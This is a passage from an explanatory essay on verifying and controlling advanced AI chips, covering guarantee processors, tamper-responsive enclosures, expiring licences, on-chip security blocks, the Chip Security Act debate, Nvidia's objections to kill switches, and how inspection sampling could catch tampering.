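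The easiest place to add the processor may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles the traffic that matters for large training runs, and data-centre operators can replace it without changing the AI chip. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in Nvidia systems. The card can also read the AI chip's memory, but a skilled owner might be able to falsify what it reads, since the data passes through other components on the way. Falsifying the data would be much harder if the processor were built into the AI chip, but adding it there would have to wait for a new chip design.

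A flexHEG system needs several kinds of physical access. Someone acceptable to all sides has to watch the factory that makes the guarantee processors and enclosures, and scan a sample of the finished devices. If the system only has to report on past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, and inspectors can check a random sample. If it has to guarantee that the chips will obey a rule in future, the enclosure must be able to disable the chip on its own, because an owner who openly abandons the agreement will not let inspectors in.

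The guarantee processor has information only about the chips it protects and those that exchange authenticated messages with it, not about unprotected chips in another building. It may also have difficulty identifying what a job is for. Software that classifies jobs by their general pattern will sometimes flag an honest developer's job, and the developer may then have to reveal secret work to show that it did nothing wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show that a different, harmless job triggers the same alarm.

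### Cooling, repair and false alarms

Any enclosure has to let out the chip's heat, which reaches 1,200 watts for a Blackwell B200. If the enclosure runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds the cooling plate as well, air or liquid has to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with metal foam, which would let air through without leaving a straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant could circulate permanently inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall. These ideas seem plausible, but a manufacturer would have to show that they work for years at full load.

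The enclosure's wall can contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if it is cut or pierced. Sensors detect the change, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If the enclosure has to disable the chip as well as erase its keys, charged capacitors could send a destructive surge through the circuits. Engineers could add this method to existing designs. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely.

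Repairs create a conflict between security and cost. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If about 330 of the interruptions were hardware faults, a sealed server with eight chips would have about one fault a year, and a sealed rack with 72 chips would have about ten. A restart can clear some faults, but others require technicians to reach the hardware.

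A large enclosure is quicker to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack. But it is more likely to contain something that needs repair, and a single break-in exposes every chip inside. Manufacturers could reduce the need for repairs by including spare chips and leaving broken ones in place. That would suit Nvidia's racks, where all the chips connect through central switches. It would work less well for Google's TPUs, which pass data from neighbour to neighbour, so a broken chip interferes with other chips' routes.

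Even if an enclosure triggered by mistake only once in a thousand years, a fleet of 100,000 would have 100 false alarms a year. If each enclosure held one H100 and destroyed it, the annual loss would be $3.4 million at the chip's release price. That is only about 0.1 per cent of the value of the chips, but each accident would destroy far more value if an enclosure held 72 of them. A response that only erases the keys would cost less, because the manufacturer could inspect the chip and issue new keys. Owners will probably accept that version much sooner.

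The sealed processors that IBM and Private Machines sell are good evidence that tamper-responsive enclosures can work at a small scale. There is less evidence for newer methods. Petrie and Aarne describe one prototype that detects intrusions with radio waves, but its builders had tested it only against metal probes.

The plan for a complete flexHEG system puts the cost at $10 million to $100 million, which is cheap compared with the data centres the system would monitor. Its estimates for the four main parts total 40 to 90 person-years of work, not including the work of combining and testing them. Under the plan, deployment could follow in two to four years if the system is easy to fit to existing servers.

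### Licences that expire

Some proposals would put the added security in firmware, so that owners could install it without changing any hardware. The firmware would stop or slow the chip unless the owner regularly obtained a new licence, a short message signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the owner could download the licence on another computer and transfer it on a storage device.

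Expiring licences would give regulators a power that location checks do not. A smuggler can disconnect a chip to stop it from revealing where it is, but the chip becomes useless once its licence expires. The regulator can refuse to issue a new licence until the owner shows where the chip is, without having to find the chip itself.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a smuggler can do before the chips stop. Ten thousand H100s with 90-day licences could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, three times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. With one-day licences, they could perform 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But daily renewal is a burden for honest owners, and a failure at the licensing office would soon stop their machines. For data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security, Petrie and Aarne suggest a one-way connection that lets licences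 in but no data out.

Licences can also force owners to install updates. Each licence can specify the oldest firmware version it will work with, so an owner who ignores a security update will be unable to use the chip once the current licence expires. A regulator could also refuse to renew a licence until an auditor has received evidence about the chip's recent work. Without that condition, a licence limits how long a chip can run but doesn't show what it computes.

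Baker and colleagues describe one variant in which a small set of the inspected party's own chips issues the licences, and the Verifier watches everything that goes in and out of them. The Verifier then learns about every licensed chip but can't refuse licences or turn any chip off, which may make the scheme easier for a rival state to accept.

A regulator would not need physical access to the chips once their owners had installed the firmware, but getting owners to install it is harder. Manufacturers can load it onto new chips before sale, but smugglers who already have older chips will not install it voluntarily. The licence also depends on the security built into today's chips, because an owner who bypasses secure boot with a physical attack can run firmware that doesn't require a licence.

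Many Intel CPUs already contain a separate processor that Intel has used to license extra features and disable stolen computers. Petrie and Aarne say only that similar firmware may be possible for AI chips, and that the companies that make the chip or its components would have to help, because they sign the firmware. A fairly cheap trial on a few hundred rented H100s could show how often licences fail to arrive and what that costs the owner.

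### Security built into new silicon

Designers of new chips would have more freedom. The 2024 CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed that each AI chip contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date and that any required licence was valid. If either check failed, it would stop the chip from working.

This resembles a firmware licence, but a circuit used only for security would enforce it. Specialists interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended a dedicated circuit because a small, simple one is easier to secure. Nvidia's chips instead use a processor with broader functions. Its access to the entire chip would help with monitoring, but its additional functions give attackers more possible weaknesses to look for.

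A dedicated module does not guarantee security. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every such module they could obtain. If a single module controls the whole chip, an attacker who defeats it gains full use of the chip.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes removing this single point of failure by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would perform a minor but essential task, such as sending data left or right depending on its address. Each would also hold an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To increase its allowance, the block generates a new random number and sends it through the owner to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and deducts one for every operation. When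 the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its task, and the chip's results become useless.

The blocks don't need to store any secrets, because they check licences with the authority's public key. An attacker who took the chip apart and read every circuit would learn nothing that helps forge a licence. An old licence would work again only if a new 128-bit random number matched an earlier one. Petrie estimates the chance of this at about 10⁻²⁵. His assumptions give about 10⁻²⁶, but both are negligible.

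The circuits would take up very little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, and with a small amount added for the other functions, a block comes to about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of them. Even if the real blocks were five times larger, the cost in chip area would be modest.

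Petrie argues that this reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to find only one weakness. Here they would have to defeat most, and perhaps all, of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of safely disabling each one. The chance of safely disabling all 1,000 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

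This calculation holds only if an attacker must defeat each block separately. If every block had the same design flaw, one discovery could defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, including some that use other kinds of cryptography and some that use none. In one design without cryptography, the block and the authority share a long list of secret bits, and each licence reveals some of them. Petrie estimates that after five years of use, an attacker could guess a valid licence in about a year, so this design would work better as a backup than as the main defence.

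The design also has practical drawbacks. A chip that loses power loses its allowance, so it needs new licences before it can work again. That would be awkward for a site without an internet connection, unless the authority had someone nearby. Each request sends about 10 kilobytes out of the building, and operators of very secure sites may worry about what else the message could contain. A flaw in the blocks could also stop honest customers from using their chips.

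Before the chips are put into use, inspectors would need to examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips, because a designer could leave a route around the blocks or add a secret way to switch them off. After that, inspectors would not need access to the chips. The blocks count operations but do not detect what the operations are for or where the chip is. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or record what the chip has done. For now, anyone who wanted to know how a licensed chip was used would still need attestation, a guarantee processor or monitors outside the chip.

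Petrie's paper presents a design but no test results from a complete block. Other engineers have developed compact versions of the main parts, including the signature circuit and a random-number generator of about 70 transistors, which makes the estimate of chip area fairly believable. The claim about security needs stronger evidence, and the best way to get it would be to make a test chip with a few hundred blocks and pay outside laboratories to attack it. A small research group could probably do that without Nvidia's help, but only the designers of AI chips can put the blocks into their products.

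## The case against building outside control into chips

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, refuses to build off-switches into them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made the best-known argument against outside control in an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Trade associations, the Chinese government and at least one prominent researcher on the governance of computing power have raised other objections.

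These critics object to different things. Reporting a chip's location reveals less than letting an outsider examine its work, and neither requires giving anyone the power to turn the chip off. People on both sides often treat an argument about one of these as if it settled the others.

### Remote disabling

Reber writes mainly about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely without the owner's consent, and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI data centres, so a hostile state that took over a kill switch could do great damage. Security engineers normally give a system several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not compromise the rest. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, and no update can remove one that is built into the silicon.

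Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each device's key so that it could read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws, users distrusted the device, and the government abandoned it. Clipper is good evidence that customers avoid products with a government key, but weaker evidence that they would avoid chips with off-switches, which need not give anyone access to data.

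The damage hackers could do depends on the chip's design. If a chip obeys an "off" command, a hacker could steal the means to send it. If chips instead stop when their licences expire, there is no such command to steal. A hacker with the licensing authority's key could keep smuggled chips running, but could stop an honest owner's chips only by preventing the owner from renewing. Suppose licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly. An attack that closed the licensing office for three days would stop a tenth of all licensed chips if every owner renewed on the last day, and none if every owner renewed a week early.

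Renewing licences early doesn't help if the authority refuses to renew them. A deliberate refusal could stop every chip within a month, and engineers can't prevent this because the licence is meant to give the authority that power. The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design remove the single weak point inside the chip, but they all depend on the same authority. A government that controlled the authority could use this power in a trade or territorial dispute unrelated to AI. If a country's banks and hospitals depended on the chips, threatening to stop them might be enough.

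Nvidia already has some of this power. Its chips accept only firmware that it has signed, and a government could order the company to sign an update that disables them. For now, an owner can decline to install the update, but an expiring licence that required recent firmware would remove that choice.

This objection applies much less to inspectors in a building. They can't turn chips off from abroad, and a host government that expels them keeps its computing power. That makes inspections easier to accept, but they cannot by themselves stop a government that has decided to break an agreement.

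### Chinese suspicion of American chips

Shortly before Reber's statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. The meeting concerned the H20, a chip made for China to comply with American export rules. *Nvidia warns of disaster if it has to put kill*, a press report, quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. This is weak evidence that such a function exists, because the experts are unnamed, and Nvidia denied the claim.

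A Chinese official can have good reason to worry about hidden functions in a chip without proof that they exist. Engineers can test how a chip responds to a million inputs and still miss a function that only one secret signal activates. The manufacturer's denial cannot settle the matter either, because its government could order it to stay silent. CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster, pointed to a Reuters report that tracking devices had turned up in products from the American server makers Dell and Supermicro. A tracker inside a server can't shut down a chip, but the report makes hidden monitoring of exported hardware seem more plausible.

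Beijing also has a commercial reason to make these accusations, since buyers who distrust Nvidia may turn to Huawei. The accusations are therefore weak evidence of what its engineers have found, but they do show that a treaty cannot depend on a switch that only one side controls.

### Location reports

Supporters of location checks reply that finding a chip is different from switching it off. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, explains that the software could neither read the chip's data nor slow the chip down. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would still work normally. This is a good answer to the comparison with Clipper.

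The group goes too far when it claims that the Act forbids kill switches. Under the text it quotes, the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A manufacturer could still add a switch, and Congress could require one later. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the original bill left open the possibility of kill switches.

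Representative Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, has announced plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip check its licence before connecting, the news site Infobae reports. This gives some evidence for critics' fear that tracking will lead to control, although Congress would have to pass a second law and manufacturers would have to add the function.

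Even a harmless location check could introduce security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects to the bill for this reason, and CGTN (2025) also warns that tracking could give attackers a way into the systems it is supposed to protect. CAIS Action Fund replies that the check would use attestation features the chips already have, so it would add no weakness to the hardware. The new software could still contain mistakes, and someone could steal the location records. A list of every large cluster would help a thief or an air force find targets, but inspectors would need the same list, and MIRI's treaty would give it to rival governments.

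The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the checks would work. In a statement on 3 March 2026, its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates" for unproven on-chip mechanisms (SIA 2026). The version of the bill that a House committee passed later that month partly addresses his objection. Rehman quotes one clause that counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism and another that limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

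Neuffer's word "untested" was fairer than "infeasible". Researchers had demonstrated timed replies on H100s, but nobody had run the method on hundreds of thousands of chips with smugglers trying to defeat it. CAIS Action Fund complains that trade associations demand proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. The government could start gathering evidence by deploying the method first in a few countries where smuggling is common.

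Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia also counts against the claim of infeasibility, though he has nothing in writing. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling location software "technically feasible to develop". Newsroom America reports that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed the claim by the bill's authors that the technology already existed. The two reports are compatible, since software can be feasible to develop before it exists.

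Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But that comparison leaves out undetected smuggling, which tracking is partly meant to find.

### Nvidia's position after November 2026

In 2025 Reber accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", and distinguished them from controls fixed in the hardware. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia will now require at some foreign cloud companies, mostly fits that position because it is open software that cannot switch off a chip. But it is hardly optional for a cloud company that has to use it to satisfy its supplier. Nvidia still opposes hidden or hardwired control but has accepted compulsory tracking for some customers.

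It is still unclear how compulsory the tool will be. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified which generations of chips the requirement covers. The arrangement also gives Nvidia more power over its customers, because it runs the service that receives their data and decides whom to supply. Three executives responsible for compliance, security and national-security risk will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Infobae, Reuters observed that this could raise concerns about concentrating power in him. The compliance chief will also report to the board, which gives some protection against interference, but the customers have no say.

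### Sales to rival suppliers

Chipmakers fear that buyers will choose a competitor whose products contain no American controls. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, makes this case in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He expects Chinese companies to advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Some friendly governments are already replacing American software, and he thinks a tracking law would deepen their suspicions. Flynn calls these suspicions unfounded, but American chipmakers could still lose sales because of them.

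The risk is smaller while Chinese chips are scarce. CAIS Action Fund argues that China cannot yet meet world demand. Both it and IAPS argue that tracking would let Washington approve more exports. Six companies that track sensitive shipments made a similar argument to congressional leaders in a letter seen by NBC News, but they would benefit if tracking became compulsory. Nobody has measured how many buyers would leave because of a location check or how many new licences it would bring. There is less to lose in China because, according to Eastland, Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue there.

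Flynn would instead give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff. That would avoid new software on the chip, but foreign buyers may also dislike visits from American officials. A treaty that covered both Huawei and Nvidia would prevent either company from gaining customers by offering chips free of controls.

### Monitoring what chips do

Flynn objects more strongly to monitoring how chips are used. He points out that the version of the Act then before the House committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could require companies to report what their customers' chips were doing. CAIS Action Fund has given assurance that the Act checks only where chips are, but this does not fully resolve his objection while the final text is unpublished.

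Location checks could plausibly lead to this kind of monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A regulator who wants to tell these uses apart will have to ask who the customer is and perhaps what the customer is computing. Chip rental therefore weakens the case for location tracking and increases the pressure to monitor more than location.

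More intrusive checks would raise legal problems abroad. The technology association TechNet warns that even the Chip Security Act could conflict with other countries' control over data within their borders, and a requirement to report workloads would make that conflict much worse. Technical readings can also reveal more than they seem to. CAIS Action Fund acknowledges that power use could show when a company is training a model. It says this to argue, correctly, that a location check collects less than Nvidia's existing tools, but the same point is a reason to be careful with the power meters and network taps proposed for a treaty.

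This objection applies more strongly to inspectors than to a well-designed chip. An inspector who copies network traffic and repeats parts of a training run may learn a company's most valuable methods, whereas a guarantee processor would in principle reveal only that the run stayed under the limit.

### Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim studies the governance of computing power and takes regulation of AI hardware seriously. In *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, he cautions that software may be able to do the same job as a hardware mechanism, and that premature advocacy can backfire.

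Given his point about software, whoever proposes new hardware should explain what it adds. A cloud provider can already see who its customers are and how many chips they rent, and it can cut them off without a switch built into the chips. If the provider is honest, a regulator can often ask it for records. New hardware is worth its cost when the provider may be lying or when the owner controls all the software on the machine. Those conditions fit a treaty between rivals much better than they fit an American cloud company.

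The Chinese regulator's complaint shows that advocacy can backfire. When the regulator summoned Nvidia, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act and Nvidia had not released Fleet Intelligence, yet the regulator cited talk of tracking and remote shutdown as a reason for suspicion. Buyers who expect controls may also stock up on older chips or switch suppliers before any controlled chip is on sale. And if a government promotes a mechanism that researchers then break, it will find it harder to win support for the next one. However, secure hardware takes years to develop, so waiting until everyone agrees that it is necessary would also be harmful. Heim's caution is a reason to fund research and public tests before a mandate.

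### Open designs and shared keys

Some of the proposals were written with these objections in mind. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on flexHEG, proposes a design that outsiders could audit and that several countries would control jointly. Publishing the design addresses the complaint about secret backdoors fairly well, provided inspectors also check samples from the factory. But Nvidia would still keep secret the design of the AI chip that sits beside the guarantee processor.

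Even an open design can give outside parties power over a chip. *Can Hardware Save Us From Software* describes how authorised parties could change flexHEG's rules through firmware updates, so a buyer who accepts a harmless rule today could face a stricter one next year. FlexHEG is also offered as a reply to both Nvidia's critics and its customers, but it was not ready for deployment and had no active projects when the essay appeared. The essay reports that the work had received about $4 million in November 2024 and produced an early prototype. It adds that hardware security brings in little revenue relative to the funding it needs.

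Designers can limit the power of those who authorise updates by giving several parties a key each and having the chip accept an instruction only if enough of them sign it. The Clipper plan split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government, so the split did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to disable a chip by command but easier to disable one by withholding a licence renewal. Suppose the United States and China hold one key each. If a disable command needs both signatures, neither country can use it alone to turn off the other's chips. If a licence renewal needs both, either country can turn off the other's chips by refusing to sign. If a renewal needs only one, each country can renew its own licences forever, so the licences restrain neither country.

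More key holders make a compromise possible. The table compares several rules for renewing licences, assuming for illustration that each holder is out of contact 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Keys a thief needs to issue licences | Time when nobody can renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.01% |
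| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 5% |

Requiring three signatures out of five protects well against theft, accidents and a single hostile government. But if the United States and China each hold one key and can each count on one ally, the fifth holder decides. Both would then work hard to choose that holder and later to influence it. Shared keys reduce the risk of one government abusing an off-switch, but a country that loses the vote could still lose its computing power.

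Baker and colleagues' scheme, in which the inspected country's own chips issue the licences, avoids this problem and largely removes the Chinese objection to remote disabling. It does this by giving up the power to enforce the agreement remotely. MIRI's inspectors would face a similar political struggle over who directs them. But people at the site would still have to carry out any order to shut down a data centre, and the host government could stop them at the gate.

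## How strong an attacker the security must withstand

Much of the disagreement about chip security comes from different assumptions about who will try to defeat it. Supporters of location checks are mostly thinking of a reseller, while the MIRI researchers are thinking of a government with its own chip laboratories. Both groups can be right about the same chip, because its security could stop a reseller but fail against such a government.

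### Three settings

Brass and Aarne grouped adversaries by their willingness to spend and their fear of getting caught. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* names three settings on the same basis, and O'Gara and colleagues use them too:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught trying.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught.
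- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

"Adversary" here has its cybersecurity meaning of anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 H100s and the rules require their owner to report on them through remote attestation. If the owner is an American cloud company under domestic law, today's security is probably adequate. The company could pay a laboratory to extract some keys and use them to sign false reports. But it would risk prosecution and its customers' trust to escape a reporting duty, and any engineer involved could go to the authorities.

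If the owner is a government that has signed a treaty, the setting is covertly adversarial. The government may gain a great deal from a hidden training run, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to evasion. The government still wants to look compliant, because otherwise it would have no reason to accept verification. The same chips are not enough by themselves, since the government might extract their keys without leaving marks an inspector could find.

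Attestation is useless against a state that has seized the chips or bought them from smugglers and doesn't mind who knows. Even a key that nobody could extract would make no difference, because the state doesn't need to forge a report. It can ignore the request for one and start training.

An owner's setting is not always obvious. Petrie and Aarne classify AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. Treating a company as covert seems the safer assumption when its next model depends on breaking the rule. A cloud provider that only rents out chips has much less to gain from breaking it. Smuggling can involve two settings at once, because the reseller in Malaysia has to stay hidden from American officials while the buyer in Shenzhen is largely beyond their reach.

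O'Gara and colleagues likewise define "tamper-proof" as protection that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat. A chip could meet that definition in Virginia and fail it in a foreign military laboratory. It could also fail in Virginia ten years later, because equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

Security against a chip owner who wants to cheat in secret doesn't have to stop every attack. One altered chip is enough to expose the owner, so inspectors need only a good chance of finding one. CNAS therefore suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

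Suppose the owner has altered a share *p* of the chips, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the owner has altered 1 per cent of the chips, 300 inspections have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the owner has altered only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 26 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

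The size of the site hardly affects these figures, as long as the site is much larger than the sample. But 0.1 per cent of a million chips is 1,000 chips, which is enough for a serious violation. The last column of the table shows how long the altered chips would take to reach MIRI's training ceiling, on MIRI's assumptions about their speed.

| Share altered | Altered chips in a million | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
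|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | about 300 | 28 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 | 12 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 | 117 days |

Repeated visits help because a good seal stays broken after tampering, so later inspections can still detect it. If the owner altered 0.1 per cent of the chips and left them in place, inspecting 300 chips a month would give a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip within a year. The forbidden run would be over long before then, but the prospect of discovery could still deter a government that values its place in the treaty.

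These figures hold only if inspectors can reach every chip. They cannot sample chips in an undeclared warehouse, and they can also miss chips from declared sites. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could tamper with a few devices and report them as lost. Hardware faults are common at large sites, so an owner could also pass off altered chips as broken. Inspectors would have to collect failed chips and treat each missing one as a possible violation. They would also have to choose the sample themselves and give the owner no time to swap chips before the inspection.

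Inspectors must also be able to recognise tampering. If 1 per cent of chips have been altered and inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, inspecting 300 chips gives a 78 per cent chance of detecting the violation. The chance falls to 26 per cent if they recognise one in ten. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, though they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. They recommend combining several kinds of seal and sensor with the cameras that data centres already have.

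MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that depends less on this skill. Inspectors and guards check that devices are correctly wired and installed but do not examine the silicon in depth. Network taps collect most of the evidence, and seals are never the only defence against tampering. The design makes the inspectors' job easier, but it relies more on the guards and on taps that engineers have not finished designing.

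Random sampling doesn't help if the owner can change every chip without leaving a mark, which a firmware flaw might allow. A hidden function added at the factory would be in every chip, so comparing chips wouldn't reveal it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might help design the security hardware and plant a subtle weakness in it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues examine such threats from design through to manufacture. They find that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommend several layers of defence.

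### Ansari's ratings

Ansari applies his standard of tamper evidence, borrowed from nuclear inspection, mainly to states. For companies and well-funded private groups, he wants evasion to cost more than compliance. Against a state, he would settle for ensuring that tampering leaves evidence that can be found later. He reasons that a state laboratory can alter a few chips, but that altering thousands one by one would be economically implausible. He worries more about a state tampering with the supply chain, which could affect a whole production run.

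His review, published in April 2026, also rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. The table gives examples.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, cloud providers' records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
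| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits on networking built into chips |

Ansari gives several mechanisms two ratings because their readiness depends on the attacker. He considers remote attestation near-term if it uses existing commercial features, but thinks it needs research before it could resist a state with physical access. He also reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. He rates this method as deployable where the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

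He rates physical inspection as the only verification method deployable today. The treaty system he describes has six core mechanisms. Four of them (on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches) still need research, and the other two are inspections and controls on the chipmaking supply chain. This is good support for MIRI's claim that a treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors.

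Ansari made the ratings himself from published work, without consulting a panel of experts. He marks down trusted execution environments partly because Nvidia's version did not yet cover several AI chips at once, but this was out of date, since Corvex had announced protected eight-chip servers the month before. His rating may still be right, because covering more chips does not help against an owner who has a laboratory.

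Ansari recognises that the comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it, whereas a crate of chips gives off nothing unusual.

### When a party may leave the agreement

Tamper evidence stops being useful when the host government expels the inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want chips to support claims about their future behaviour as well as their past, but a tamper-evident seal can't enforce a promise about the future.

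Suppose a government with 100,000 H100s behind tamper-evident seals expels the inspectors. On MIRI's assumptions, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Now suppose each chip is in a tamper-responsive enclosure that takes a laboratory team a day to defeat, and the government has 100 such teams. If each chip joined the run as soon as a team freed it, the smaller run would take about 15 days and the larger one about five months.

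Other governments could use that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare an attack on the site. But the delay depends heavily on assuming one day per chip. The smaller run would take about seven weeks if each chip took ten days, or just over three days if a team could free 20 chips a day. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale, but they find it hard to estimate the cost for each additional device.

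They also take large-scale attacks more seriously than Ansari does. They argue that a state that has openly left a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find a weakness and then make the attack routine. This is financially plausible, since 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion at their release price, and spending $3,400 to open each one would add only a tenth to that. Ansari's view is more convincing for a covert cheat, who would also have to hide the laboratories.

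A state that has left the treaty doesn't need its chips to sign reports, so a response that only erases their keys won't stop it from using them. The response has to stop the chips from computing. A designer could try to do this by encrypting firmware the chip needs to run, so that losing the key makes the chip unusable. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the state could use all its chips if it obtained one readable copy of the firmware, which a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak. Permanently damaging the chip is more secure, but owners are reluctant to accept this because of the risk of false alarms.

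MIRI's treaty relies instead on the threat that other countries would destroy the chips. Tamper response gives those countries another option and time to consider it. It also works on a smuggled chip whose location nobody knows, provided the manufacturer installed it before the sale.

CNAS proposes introducing stronger protection in stages and using chips in riskier places as their security improves. The Commerce Department could grant export licences for particular countries according to the chip's security features. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to add those features and let regulators learn from the protection's use in a low-risk country before relying on it in China.

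### Bank modules and pay-TV cards

Banks have long used sealed processors, called hardware security modules, to protect the keys behind customers' PINs. The American FIPS 140 standard grades such devices on four levels. Broadly, level 2 requires tamper evidence, and level 4 requires an enclosure that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the secrets inside. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices, all of them sealed processors made by IBM or Private Machines.

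These devices have a good public record, but it does not show how well they would withstand an attack by a state, and researchers did break an older IBM device. Manufacturers publish little about the devices' defences, and a bank keeps its modules in a guarded building because it wants the secrets to stay safe. A level 4 certificate also covers only part of what a treaty would need. A module only has to erase its keys in time, but a seized AI chip could still be valuable for training after its keys were erased.

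Pay-TV companies had to give security devices to people who wanted to defeat them. Their decoders used smartcards to control which channels a household could watch. Pirates broke several generations of these cards and sold copies, and the companies responded by posting new cards to their subscribers. They could afford this because each card cost very little. A manufacturer can't replace a $34,000 AI chip every time someone finds a weakness in it, and smugglers would not return the old chips.

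Bank cards are also in their owners' hands, and they work well without being unbreakable. A thief who defeats one card gets access to only one account, and the bank can cancel the card. If each AI chip has its own key, an attacker who defeats one chip likewise gets only that chip's key. The regulator can stop accepting the stolen key, but unlike a cancelled bank card, the chip will keep working unless it has an off-switch.

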